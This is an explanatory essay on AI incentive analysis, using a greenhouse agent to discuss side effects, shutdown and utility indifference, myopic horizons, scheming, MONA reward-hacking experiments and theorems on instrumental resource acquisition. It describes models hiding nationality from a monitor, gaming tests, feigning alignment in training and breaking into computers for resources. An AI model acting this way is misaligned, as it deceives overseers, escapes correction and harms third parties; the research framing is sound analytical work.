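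Even with closure, the agent may still act outside when doing so does not interfere with its goal. If a telephone call takes no time away from the tomatoes, a policy of making a thousand pointless calls a day gives the agent the same utility as a policy of making none.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) traces side effects to objectives of the form "perform task X", when the designer usually wanted something closer to "perform task X within common-sense limits on what happens to the surroundings". The paper argues that side effects are likely to be negative on average, because the surroundings may already reflect what people want and a disruption tends to move them away from that state. A designer can penalise the agent for knocking over a particular vase, but nobody can list everything that might get broken. The paper therefore considers penalising change to the environment in general,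 or giving the agent a limited budget of impact.

Such a penalty makes a local goal no longer local, because the agent's utility now depends on the stream. This gives the agent a reason to control the stream. It might use less fertiliser, but depending on how the designer measures change, it might also try to stop other people from fishing there.

Another option is to inspect what leaves the greenhouse. A comment under *Locality of goals* describes a boundary called a Markov blanket, where things outside depend on what is inside only through a summary. In the greenhouse, that summary might be the crates of tomatoes, the drain water, the waste heat and the telephone calls. An operator who checked all of these could catch side effects without adding anything to the agent's utility. This works only if the list is complete and the operator can recognise harm in what leaves, which is easier with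 fertiliser in the drain water than with the content of a telephone call.

Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive is enough for safety only if the part of the world in question is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions. The stream is unstable because ordinary gardening can ruin it. A single example of ordinary behaviour with a bad outcome shows that something is unstable, but the paper describes proving stability as an open challenge.

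Farquhar and colleagues also connect this to a problem that Armstrong and Gorman identified in 2021, that an agent might systematically influence a variable that carries information about its utility, even without any incentive to do so. The stream is such a variable. If heavy crops usually go with heavy use of fertiliser, a polluted stream is evidence of a good harvest, and an agent that pushes the harvest as high as it can will tend to pollute the stream systematically, not just by occasional accident.

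*Counterfactual control incentives* contains a similar warning about recommender systems. It describes a system built to have no incentive to control users' future opinions. The system shows users a series of cat posts without considering how the posts might change what they like, but the diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the opinions. The system may therefore change users' opinions without having any incentive to do so.

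### Closure and correction

In the original greenhouse, the agent had one reason to be careful with the stream, because dead fish might lead the operator to stop the run. Strict closure removes this reason, because it conflicts with *live correction*, the ability to change or stop an agent during the episode. An operator who can stop the run on day 12 can affect the harvest, so the operator's office is an outside ancestor of the utility. Keeping the stop button but preventing the agent from influencing the office could work if the operator stopped runs only for unrelated reasons, such as a staff shortage. But an operator who watches the agent and stops it when it behaves badly is responding to its decisions, which creates the path decision → office → stop → tomatoes. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a "shutdown problem" by a similar path, from an AI system's first decision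 through a human's request, the system's second decision and the shutdown to the human's utility. One proposed remedy, *utility indifference*, removes the agent's instrumental control incentive on the request by giving it a finely tuned compensation if the human asks it to shut down. But as Carey and Everitt note, the agent then needn't have any incentive to preserve equipment used only for shutdown, to ensure that the human gives the right instruction, or to avoid creating other agents that resist correction. An operator who wants strict closure therefore has to wait until day 30 to correct the agent, and by then the fish may be dead.

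## Why does a short horizon carry a guarantee that a boundary in space lacks?

Day 31 cannot affect a harvest weighed on day 30, because causes come before their effects. Nobody has to build that boundary, whereas the operator needed a battery, insulated walls, a water tank and locked settings to close the greenhouse, and one forgotten route into it would have spoiled the result.

### The argument from time order

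Give every variable in a causal graph a date, so that the grid's voltage on day 12 and its voltage on day 31 are different variables. The argument then has four steps:

1. A cause comes before its effect. If there is an arrow $X \to Y$, then $t(X) < t(Y)$, where $t$ is the time at which a variable takes its value.
2. Dates therefore increase along every directed path, so an ancestor is always earlier than its descendants.
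3. The utility $U$ takes its value by some time $T$ and doesn't change afterwards.
4. Every ancestor of $U$ is therefore earlier than $T$, and nothing later than $T$ can be an ancestor of $U$.

By the path test, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on anything after $T$. It wouldn't value control over the later world either, because no change there could affect the harvest.

We don't need to know what the environment contains to make this argument. A telephone that arrives on day 5 may add hundreds of arrows to the graph, but they all point forward in time, and even a more capable agent can't change that.

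The designer has to make sure the third step holds. The weight of the tomatoes on day 30 can't change afterwards, but a reward stored in a computer's memory can if somebody is able to alter it after the episode. A short look-ahead is not enough, because a goal can be short-sighted and still have no last date after which nothing counts. *Locality of goals* gives the example of wanting, at every moment for ever, to eat an ice cream within four hours of that moment.

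What people expect to happen after the horizon can also affect what happens before it. Suppose a merchant will lend the greenhouse agent fertiliser on day 5 in return for a payment on day 40. The payment comes too late to affect the harvest, but the merchant will only lend the fertiliser if he expects to be paid. The agent therefore has a reason to make a convincing promise, but no reason to keep it. If the merchant insists on an automatic payment, the agent will set one up, and its goal for day 30 will cause a payment on day 40. The agent may also exhaust the soil, since it has no stake in the next crop. The guarantee covers only the agent's reasons to control the world after day 30, so the agent can still affect that world.

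### Walls and the speed of light

Space has no such order, so influence can cross the greenhouse wall in either direction. Whether it does depends on what the wall is made of and what people have connected through it.

Physics provides one general limit, because no signal travels faster than light. For the agent to gain by influencing a distant place, a signal has to reach that place and an effect has to come back before the episode ends. If the episode lasts for a time $T$ and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, this is impossible only at distances

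$$d > \frac{cT}{2}.$$

| Length of the episode | The limit excludes only places further away than |
|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km |
| 85 milliseconds | 12,700 km |
| 1 second | 150,000 km |
| 1 day | 13 billion km |
| 30 days | 390 billion km |

The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so the limit excludes the far side only if the episode lasts less than about 85 milliseconds. A radio signal following the surface would take about 133 milliseconds to make the round trip, but the guarantee must hold for the shortest possible route, which is straight through the planet. For a 30-day episode, the limit excludes only places more than 15 light-days away, about 2,600 times as far as the Sun. The agent could therefore, in principle, benefit from influencing any power station, office or data centre in existence.

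Ruling out value of control requires twice the distance. That concept assumes the agent can already set the distant variable, so only the return journey takes time. A place must therefore be more than 30 light-days away to ensure that nothing that happens there during the episode can matter. Both limits follow from time order, because an effect from any place beyond them would arrive after day 30.

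Most influence travels far more slowly than light. If the power company takes three days to repair a line, an agent with a one-day horizon gains nothing by asking for the repair. Shortening the horizon can therefore also rule out some routes through the outside world, but this depends on how quickly the company works, and the agent might find a faster route.

An agent still has incentives to control the outside world before its horizon ends. The greenhouse agent's reasons to influence the grid and the operator's office all concerned the harvest on day 30, so a horizon that ends on day 30 removes none of them.

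### Optimizing through some variables and not others

In *Partial Agency* (2019), AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposed a frame that covers both kinds of boundary. A partial agent raises its score through some channels of influence and leaves others unused. For example, a good forecaster updates its beliefs to fit the world without changing the world to make them true. Demski also counts short-sighted agents and agents that respect an off switch as partial agents.

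A colleague of Demski's called the phenomenon "stop-gradients", after a technique in machine learning. Training usually involves calculating how a small change to each of a system's parameters would alter its score. A stop-gradient makes the calculation treat some quantity as a constant, even though the parameters affect it.

The greenhouse shows what this would mean for a boundary in space. Take again the call to the power company that costs 1 kg of tomatoes but raises the expected harvest from 96 to 98.6 kg. Write the expected harvest as $h(a, g)$, where $a$ is the agent's action and $g$ is the chance of steady power, which itself depends on $a$. A full agent maximises

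$$h(a, g(a)),$$

so it calls. A partial agent treats $g$ as fixed. It counts the 1 kg that the call costs but not the improvement in the grid, so it doesn't call.

A local goal restricts what $h$ measures but leaves the channel $g(a)$ open. To show the restraint that people hoped for, the agent would also have to ignore that channel and give up 2.6 kg. With a short horizon, an agent whose goal really ends on day 30 gives up nothing by ignoring later days, because events from day 31 onward can't affect earlier ones. Both boundaries involve not optimizing through certain variables, but with the boundary in space, using those variables would help the agent.

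Partial agency is common, although Demski had long assumed that attempts to build partial agents would fail because instrumental convergence would push them towards using every channel. *Partial Agency* tentatively attributes the prevalence of partial agency to how learning works. To learn, a system has to face similar situations repeatedly and get feedback on each, which divides its experience into episodes.

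The main example is supervised learning, in which a system learns to give the right answers to a series of questions. Suppose the system could make question 2 easier by giving a slightly worse answer to question 1. Training penalises the parts of the system responsible for the worse answer, then rewards whichever parts did well on question 2, including parts that did nothing to make it easier. The manipulative parts receive the whole penalty but only a share of the reward, so training tends to select against them. Demski presents this as a rough intuition and asks whether anyone can formalise it.

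A follow-up by Demski defines myopia, or short-sightedness, using weights. Let $f_n(i)$ be the weight of reward $i$ in decision $n$. A system that cares only about its immediate reward has $f_n(n) = 1$ and gives every other reward a weight of 0. The objective is myopic if the weights can't be written as a function of $i$ alone. For example, a greenhouse agent that cares only about the current month, every month, is myopic because it gives February's harvest no weight in January and full weight in February. An agent that only ever cares about one harvest on one date is not myopic by this definition, although it has no reason to control anything after that date, because later events can't affect the harvest.

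### Selection across episodes

An operator who runs many greenhouses might compare the harvests each month and copy the software from the best ones. Suppose one agent gives up a little of its January harvest to improve the soil. If it stays in the same greenhouse, it gets a bigger harvest in February, and the operator copies it. This can happen even if no agent cares about February. February's harvest still can't affect January's, but the operator chooses what to copy after seeing February's harvest, so a goal that ends in January doesn't limit what the copying selects for.

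*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this effect with deliberately simple tasks. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive. An incentive to cause this shift is "hidden" if the system doesn't learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training.

In one task, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Its reward is:

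| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next one, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the training method to count only the present reward, so the agent should learn to defect, and with an ordinary training method it nearly always did.

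They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the speed of learning. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though the rewards and the short-sighted inner training method had not changed. Results were similar in a second task, where a system predicts two random numbers and a bad prediction of one makes the other easier to predict next time.

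Selection over a longer period explains only part of this, since some agents cooperated even when the comparison covered a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also plays a part, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the round before and so tends to have a better score. To check this, they tried Q-learning without a population, again counting only the present reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It had mostly repeated its previous action, which made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

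One remedy that worked in these tasks is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, as if the operator moved each agent to another greenhouse every month. An agent that improves the soil then leaves the benefit to a competitor. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases with small populations and short intervals.

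The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service. There, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and affected how likely they were to come back. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than about 60 percent accurate; in less accurate ones, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. All of these environments were built so that influencing the future would be rewarded, so the experiments show that selection can undo a short horizon, but not how often it would in practice.

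### Copies and predictors

Causal diagrams include only the effects of an agent's decision, but some agents might decide on other grounds. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the agent cannot change the previous choice, and defecting adds 1/2 whatever that choice was. *Causal decision theory*, under which an agent considers only the effects of its action, therefore recommends defecting.

Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent instead judges each action by how good an outcome it should expect given that it takes that action. If the agent runs the same program every round and is sure that it always makes the same choice, then cooperating is evidence that it cooperated earlier and will get a reward of 0, while defecting is evidence that it will get −1/2. The agent cooperates to get the better present reward, and this benefits the next round. *Partial Agency* describes evidential agents as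 less partial than causal ones because they treat more channels as legitimate ways to get what they want.

Uncertainty can have a similar effect on an agent that reasons causally. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* lists ways in which a short-sighted agent may behave like a far-sighted one, including a case where an agent's action might be swapped with another's. Suppose each of two greenhouse agents can spend 1 kg of its own harvest to add 2 kg to the other's. With probability $p$, a fault swaps their choices. An agent that chooses to help then expects to change its own harvest by

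$$-(1-p) + 2p = 3p - 1 \text{ kg}.$$

If $p$ is greater than 1/3, helping is the selfish choice. Xu and Hubinger compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know which position in society they will occupy. They apply the same idea to an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or deployed. It might behave deceptively even if it cares only about the present episode, because the expected gain is greater than the expected loss.

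These cases don't refute the argument from time order, because nothing in a later episode causes anything in an earlier one. But an agent can act in ways that serve later episodes without having any causal reason to influence them, so a diagram that shows no path is weaker evidence about how such an agent will behave.

### An agent that cares beyond the episode

The argument also assumes that the trained agent has the short horizon its designers intended. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes *myopic training*, which scores only near-term results, from *myopic cognition*, in which the agent pursues only near-term results. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition, but doesn't guarantee it.

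Suppose the operator trains the greenhouse agent on thousands of thirty-day runs. An agent that values the harvest on day 30 and one that values healthy plants for years to come could behave identically in every run and get the same scores. The second agent has a reason to influence what happens after day 30. If it understands that a poor score would lead the operator to change its goal, it also has a reason to do well in training and wait. Xu and Hubinger argue that limiting the horizon in time fails to prevent deception in several ways, although a short horizon seems as if it should work, because deception can be seen as giving up reward now for reward later.

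Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* considers schemers, AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. It calls the goals that could motivate such a plan *beyond-episode goals*. How easily training could produce a schemer depends partly on how an AI system's mind is organised. If its goal is separate from its general ability to plan, which Carlsmith calls "clean" goal-directedness, a small change could redirect that ability towards a more distant goal. In a "messy" system, goals, habits, beliefs and skills are mixed together, so becoming a schemer might take changes to much of the system.

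A messy schemer might also do its job worse. In Carlsmith's example, an animal lover takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. The animal lover is likely to be gentler with the animals and distracted by horror, and so less efficient than a coworker who simply enjoys the tasks. Training that rewards performance might then favour an agent that cares about the task itself. But spies and others do work well for hidden purposes, and Carlsmith leaves the question open. Carlsmith also notes that scheming may require more planning than the training tasks do, so competence at a task is not alone evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

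### Training with a one-step horizon

*MONA* uses a very short horizon to deal with *reward hacking*, where a system gets a high reward in a way that its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, the greenhouse agent might first move the operator's scale onto a slope and later weigh the tomatoes on it.

An agent trained only on immediate rewards has no incentive to prepare such a hack, but might not prepare anything useful either. The method therefore adds a reward for steps that an overseer expects to be useful later:

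$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \left( r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a) \right),$$

where $s$ is the present state, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer judges each step without waiting to see what comes of it. As with the merchant's belief in a payment, the judgement is about the future but comes before it.

The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

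- *Test-driven development.* A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they cover. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but very simple tests, some with the same answer throughout, and then poor code that passed them. The short-horizon model earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
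- *Loan applications.* The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it on the basis of the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow does so 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't notice. The short-horizon model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
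- *Camera Dropbox.* In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With a one-step horizon and good approval, it pushed in one.

To test whether nationality caused the loan decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the short-horizon model's barely changed. A fourth setting, a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to make two bidders cooperate to keep prices low, but under both methods the bidders raised their bids to their limits.

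The approval has to come from the overseer's own prediction. In one experiment, the researchers instead calculated approval from the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task. The model being trained then learned to hide hints about nationality in its summaries again, because the copy reacted to them. This kind of approval depends on the action's actual consequences, so it lengthens the horizon. If the overseer waited for the final result in the real environment, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

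The drawback is that the agent can learn only long-term strategies that make sense to the overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move, known as Move 37, that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* argues that this method would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. The agent can still improve on human experts. If the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The researchers don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring and correction would usually be enough for those systems.

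Some reward hacks remain possible. A single step can be a hack, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests. A short-sighted agent might also take the first step of a longer hack because that step happens to earn an immediate reward. The agent also has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. In the greenhouse, the overseer would be the operator, whose judgement is an outside variable, so the method replaces the agent's reasons to control later days with a reason to influence someone beyond the wall today.

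*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later tested what happens when the approval is imperfect. It first checked the data released with the original experiments, without repeating the full training. In those data, the ordinarily trained agent hacked its reward 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. The short-horizon agent with exact approval hacked its reward 0 percent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

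Heath then replaced the exact approval with simple statistical models that estimated how likely each action was to be part of intended behaviour or of a hack. The best of these agents never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack, and that longer training might either make the agent behave as intended more often or bring the hacking back.

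## Why would an agent with a local goal take computing power and other resources from outside?

When the operator closed the greenhouse, the agent could call only four places, and none of them could help it think. Suppose it can also reach a data centre that rents out computing time. The battery, the water tank and the locked settings don't stop the agent from using this connection. A horizon that ends on day 30 doesn't stop it either, since the agent can use the extra computing time before then.

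Two well-known examples involve agents that would benefit from thinking more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) recounts one from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof. In another version, the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine converts the whole solar system, and Minsky is named only as a possible source.

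The other example is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. A later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), explains why it would want the resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks.

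Proving a theorem and playing chess are both narrow goals, since one could check the proof or watch the game without leaving the room. But their narrowness doesn't limit how much computation is useful. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources help you play better, you should try to get more resources. This applies to local goals too, because more resources can still help an agent achieve them.

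### The agent's thinking as a cause of the harvest

The path to the tomatoes is:

decision to rent → outside computer → quality of later decisions → tomatoes

The harvest depends on how well the agent chooses the temperature on day 3, just as it depends on the water. The agent's thinking is therefore a causal ancestor of its utility, and so is anything outside that improves that thinking.

This path is easy to miss in an influence diagram. The incentive definitions assume an optimal agent, which already has the best growing plan, however long that plan would take to find, so extra computing time would not help it. To represent an agent with limited computing power, we can draw its later decisions as ordinary variables whose quality depends on the computers available. The choice of whether to rent computers is then the only decision node, and the path test applies as before.

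For example, suppose that the agent simulates growing plans and uses the best one it finds. The yields of possible plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100 kg, and the simulations are accurate. If it simulates $n$ plans drawn at random, the best has an expected yield of

$$100 \times \frac{n}{n+1} \text{ kg}.$$

| Plans simulated | Expected harvest |
|---|---|
| 9 | 90 kg |
| 99 | 99 kg |
| 999 | 99.9 kg |
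| 9,999 | 99.99 kg |

If the greenhouse computer has time to simulate nine plans, renting enough outside computing time to simulate another 90 adds 9 kg, two and a half times what the call to the power company was worth. Simulating 900 more adds only 0.9 kg. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if outside computing time cost the agent nothing, it would always want more.

Renting is only one way to get computing power. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to obtain resources that belong to others. He adds that an agent will want resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. A utility function based on tomato weight assigns the same value to renting a computer and breaking into one, unless they lead to different harvests.

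### A model of regions and resources

Some people have argued that a powerful AI system would simply leave humanity alone, perhaps because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to examine this argument. The universe consists of $n$ regions, and region $i$ is in some state $s_i$. At each time step the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for every region, and the region's next state is

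$$T_i(a_i, s_i),$$

which depends only on what the agent does there and on the region's present state. The agent cares about the final state of the universe, and its utility is a sum over regions:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action returns some resources to the pool. Besides energy and matter, a machine or a technique counts as a resource if having it makes new actions possible.

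Nothing passes from one region to another except through this pool. In effect, every region has perfect walls, and the only traffic across them is what the agent itself carries:

action in region $h$ → resource pool → action in region $a$ → state of region $a$ → utility

The theorems use five definitions:

- The agent is *indifferent* to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state of that region.
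- A *null action* returns no resources beyond those the agent put in.
- A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region, each of which returns at least everything it used, and at least one of which returns something more.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.
- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves spare.

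An agent with a local goal is indifferent to every region outside its domain. Solar panels illustrate a "cheap lunch" because they eventually generate as much energy as it takes to make them, although the formal definition requires every step to break even.

*Theorem 1.* Suppose the agent is indifferent to region $i$, and some cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region $i$.

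The agent loses nothing by taking resources from an outside region, because its actions there return whatever resources they use and it doesn't care what happens to the region. So indifference alone doesn't protect the region, although the agent might still leave it untouched.

*Theorem 2.* Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without additional resources. Suppose that a plan $b$ for those regions would yield $U(b) > u$, and that a compatible cheap lunch in region $i$ supplies the resources $b$ needs. If the agent is indifferent to that region, then *every* optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region $i$.

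The proof compares two strategies. One combines plan $b$ with the cheap lunch. This is possible because the lunch uses only spare resources and provides what $b$ requires. The other, $e$, is any strategy that takes only null actions in region $i$. It gets nothing new from that region, so its actions elsewhere can yield at most $u$. Because the agent is indifferent, region $i$ contributes the same constant, $u_i$, in both cases. Therefore

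$$U(b) + u_i > u + u_i \geq U(e).$$

Whatever $e$ is, the combined strategy beats it. No strategy that takes only null actions in region $i$ can be optimal.

*Theorem 3.* Now suppose that the agent does care about region $i$, and let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. Under the other conditions of Theorem 2, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action there if

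$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i.$$

The gain elsewhere outweighs the loss in region $i$, even if the lunch leaves that region in its worst state and the alternative would have left it in its best.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are easy and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are useful for identifying what someone must show to claim that an agent will leave a region alone, namely that stripping the region would use more resources than it yields. Showing that more energy is available elsewhere isn't enough, because the agent could take that as well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that stripping the Earth's surface would be a net loss, since each square metre receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and living things hold about 100 million joules more per square metre of land.

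They likewise argue that the agent will trade with the people in a region for as long as trading brings in more than taking their resources. By the same logic, the greenhouse agent pays the data centre's bills only while paying is the better way to get computing time.

### A universe of eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. In every region, the agent can do two things at each time step:

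- burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into X for good and yields one unit of energy
- spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0

The agent's utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's count multiplied by a weight $w_i$.

Suppose a universe has two regions. Region $a$ contains four 0s and has a weight of 1. Region $h$ contains four usable bits and has a weight of 0. The agent starts with no energy. If it stays out of region $h$, it has to burn some of the bits it cares about to get the energy to change the others. It can then burn two and change two at best, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four bits in region $h$, it can change all four in region $a$.

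| Bits burned in region $h$ | Best utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

Burning needs no energy to start, so region $h$ offers a free lunch. With $u = 2$ and $U(b) = 4$, Theorem 2 implies that every optimal strategy takes something from region $h$. The table shows that taking everything is the only optimal choice.

The agent leaves region $h$ alone only if it cares about the region enough. Suppose the region's four bits are all 1s, each worth $w$ to the agent. Leaving them intact gives $2 + 4w$ and burning them gives 4, so the agent spares the region if $w$ is greater than 1/2, which is also the point where the condition in Theorem 3 stops holding. The agent may still change a region it cares about. If region $h$ held 0s with a weight of 3, the agent would burn region $a$ to change them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever the weights, the agent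 burns or sets to 1 nearly every bit in a region, and that people living there would be unlikely to get what they want.

### What the model leaves out

Real regions aren't independent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that physics is continuous and has no built-in boundaries between regions. Weather and smoke can enter the greenhouse without the agent carrying them, which gives the agent more reasons to care about the outside. These can be reasons to interfere with the outside or to leave it alone. For example, burning down the neighbouring forest for energy might fill the greenhouse with smoke, which would give the agent a reason to leave the forest standing.

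The agent in the model also finds the best possible strategy, which no real system can do in a complicated world. The theorems therefore describe what an agent would do if it could work out how, and don't predict when a less capable agent would start taking resources. This limitation matters most for computing power, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that only an agent with limited ability to compute may have an incentive to acquire more of it. The theorems fit fuel and raw materials well, but not the computing power that Minsky's machine needs. The model could imitate that need by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it obtains certain resources, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such fixes ad hoc.

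Finally, the model doesn't place the agent in any of the regions, so it can represent the agent's survival and self-improvement only crudely. A real agent runs on a computer that uses electricity and sits in a building, so somebody can damage it, move it or add memory to it.

### Thorstad's challenge

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks it would take a much stronger premise than results like these to support the claim that AI could permanently disempower humanity. A wide range of agents would have to be likely to pursue some means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control for good. The fact that money is useful to someone doesn't show that he will rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he may also value fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

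Applied to the model of regions, the criticism is first that Theorems 1 and 2 are unsurprising. An agent that cares nothing for people won't treat them well, just as Thorstad, who cares little for the welfare of coffee beans, grinds them every morning. But an argument about AI in general also has to cover agents that do care about people. The designers presumably set the weight on region $h$, and they could make it large. Theorem 3 is then about trade-offs, and moral philosophers have long studied these and found many ways to resist the worst ones. An agent could observe moral constraints, avoid risk, or have a utility function with an upper limit. It could also estimate the probability $\gamma$ that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by $\gamma$ or $\gamma^2$.

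Thorstad also objects that the model assumes an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand why it shouldn't. Existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence of moral understanding, but only weak evidence of how a system would act during a long, unmonitored task.

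These objections weaken the catastrophic conclusion more than the claim about local goals. Several of the proposed remedies give the agent a stake in region $h$, so its goal is no longer local. Without such a stake, an upper limit on utility does little. Utility in the eight-bit universe can't exceed 4, but the agent still burns region $h$ because it gains from doing so and loses nothing there. Risk aversion might even lead the greenhouse agent to collect spare generators.

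The multiplier $\gamma$ is more promising. Suppose one plan yields 100 kg but has a $\gamma$ of 0.5, while a harmless plan yields 90 kg. The agent compares 50 with 90 and picks the harmless plan. But $\gamma$ concerns catastrophes, so a plan that uses a stranger's idle computers overnight would have a $\gamma$ close to 1, and the multiplier would hardly discourage it.

Thorstad is right, however, that the theorems don't show how much an agent will take, because a single non-null action is enough to satisfy them. In the greenhouse, the first 90 extra simulations are worth 9 kg and the next 900 are worth 0.9 kg, so even a slight disadvantage to running more could lead the agent to stop early.

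The 2026 paper also discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and others that doesn't use regions or resources. It shows that, of all the ways to reassign rewards among an environment's possible states, at least as many favour an option that leads to many states as favour one that leads to few. Shutdown is usually a single state, so most reassignments favour other options over it. Thorstad replies by imagining a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same count, most agents would go there. If one objects that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, then we can also learn little about shutdown from the number of states.

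A local goal makes this reply stronger. All states with the same harvest have the same utility, so the greenhouse agent has no reason to prefer an option just because it leads to a thousand different arrangements of the outside world. The argument about computing power requires only that the extra computing time raises the harvest, so it doesn't depend on counting those arrangements.

### Resources that serve any goal

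Tarsney objects instead that the model of regions gives only limited support to a claim about agents in general, because it assumes particular rules for how regions change and how resources produce more resources. His own model has no such rules. He counts computing power, like money and energy, among the resources that might extend an agent's set of lotteries in every direction, though he warns that this is a considerable idealization.

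A local goal does not remove an agent's incentive to acquire a resource that lets it shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Tarsney's proof applies to any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another. An agent that cares only about a local harvest, for example, could use the resource to shift some probability from a poor harvest to a good one.

The agent would also accept some risk to get the resource. Suppose it can stay with its nine plans and expect 90 kg, or break into the data centre and expect 99 kg. With probability $p$, the owners notice and the operator shuts the agent down, which leaves no harvest at all. Breaking in is better if

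$$(1 - p) \times 99 > 90,$$

that is, if $p$ is less than 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the agent could already simulate 99 plans, it would accept a risk of only about 0.9 percent to be able to simulate 999.

Tarsney's negative result, that no ranking by power can predict every choice, also applies to resources. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can take either a generator or a computer. The generator lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The computer lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should take the generator, because its chance of a good outcome is then 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants just one of the four should take the computer, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. So knowing that a goal is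 local doesn't tell us which outside resources the agent will want. We also need to know whether it is trying to avoid a particular outcome, such as a ruined crop, or to bring one about, such as a record crop.

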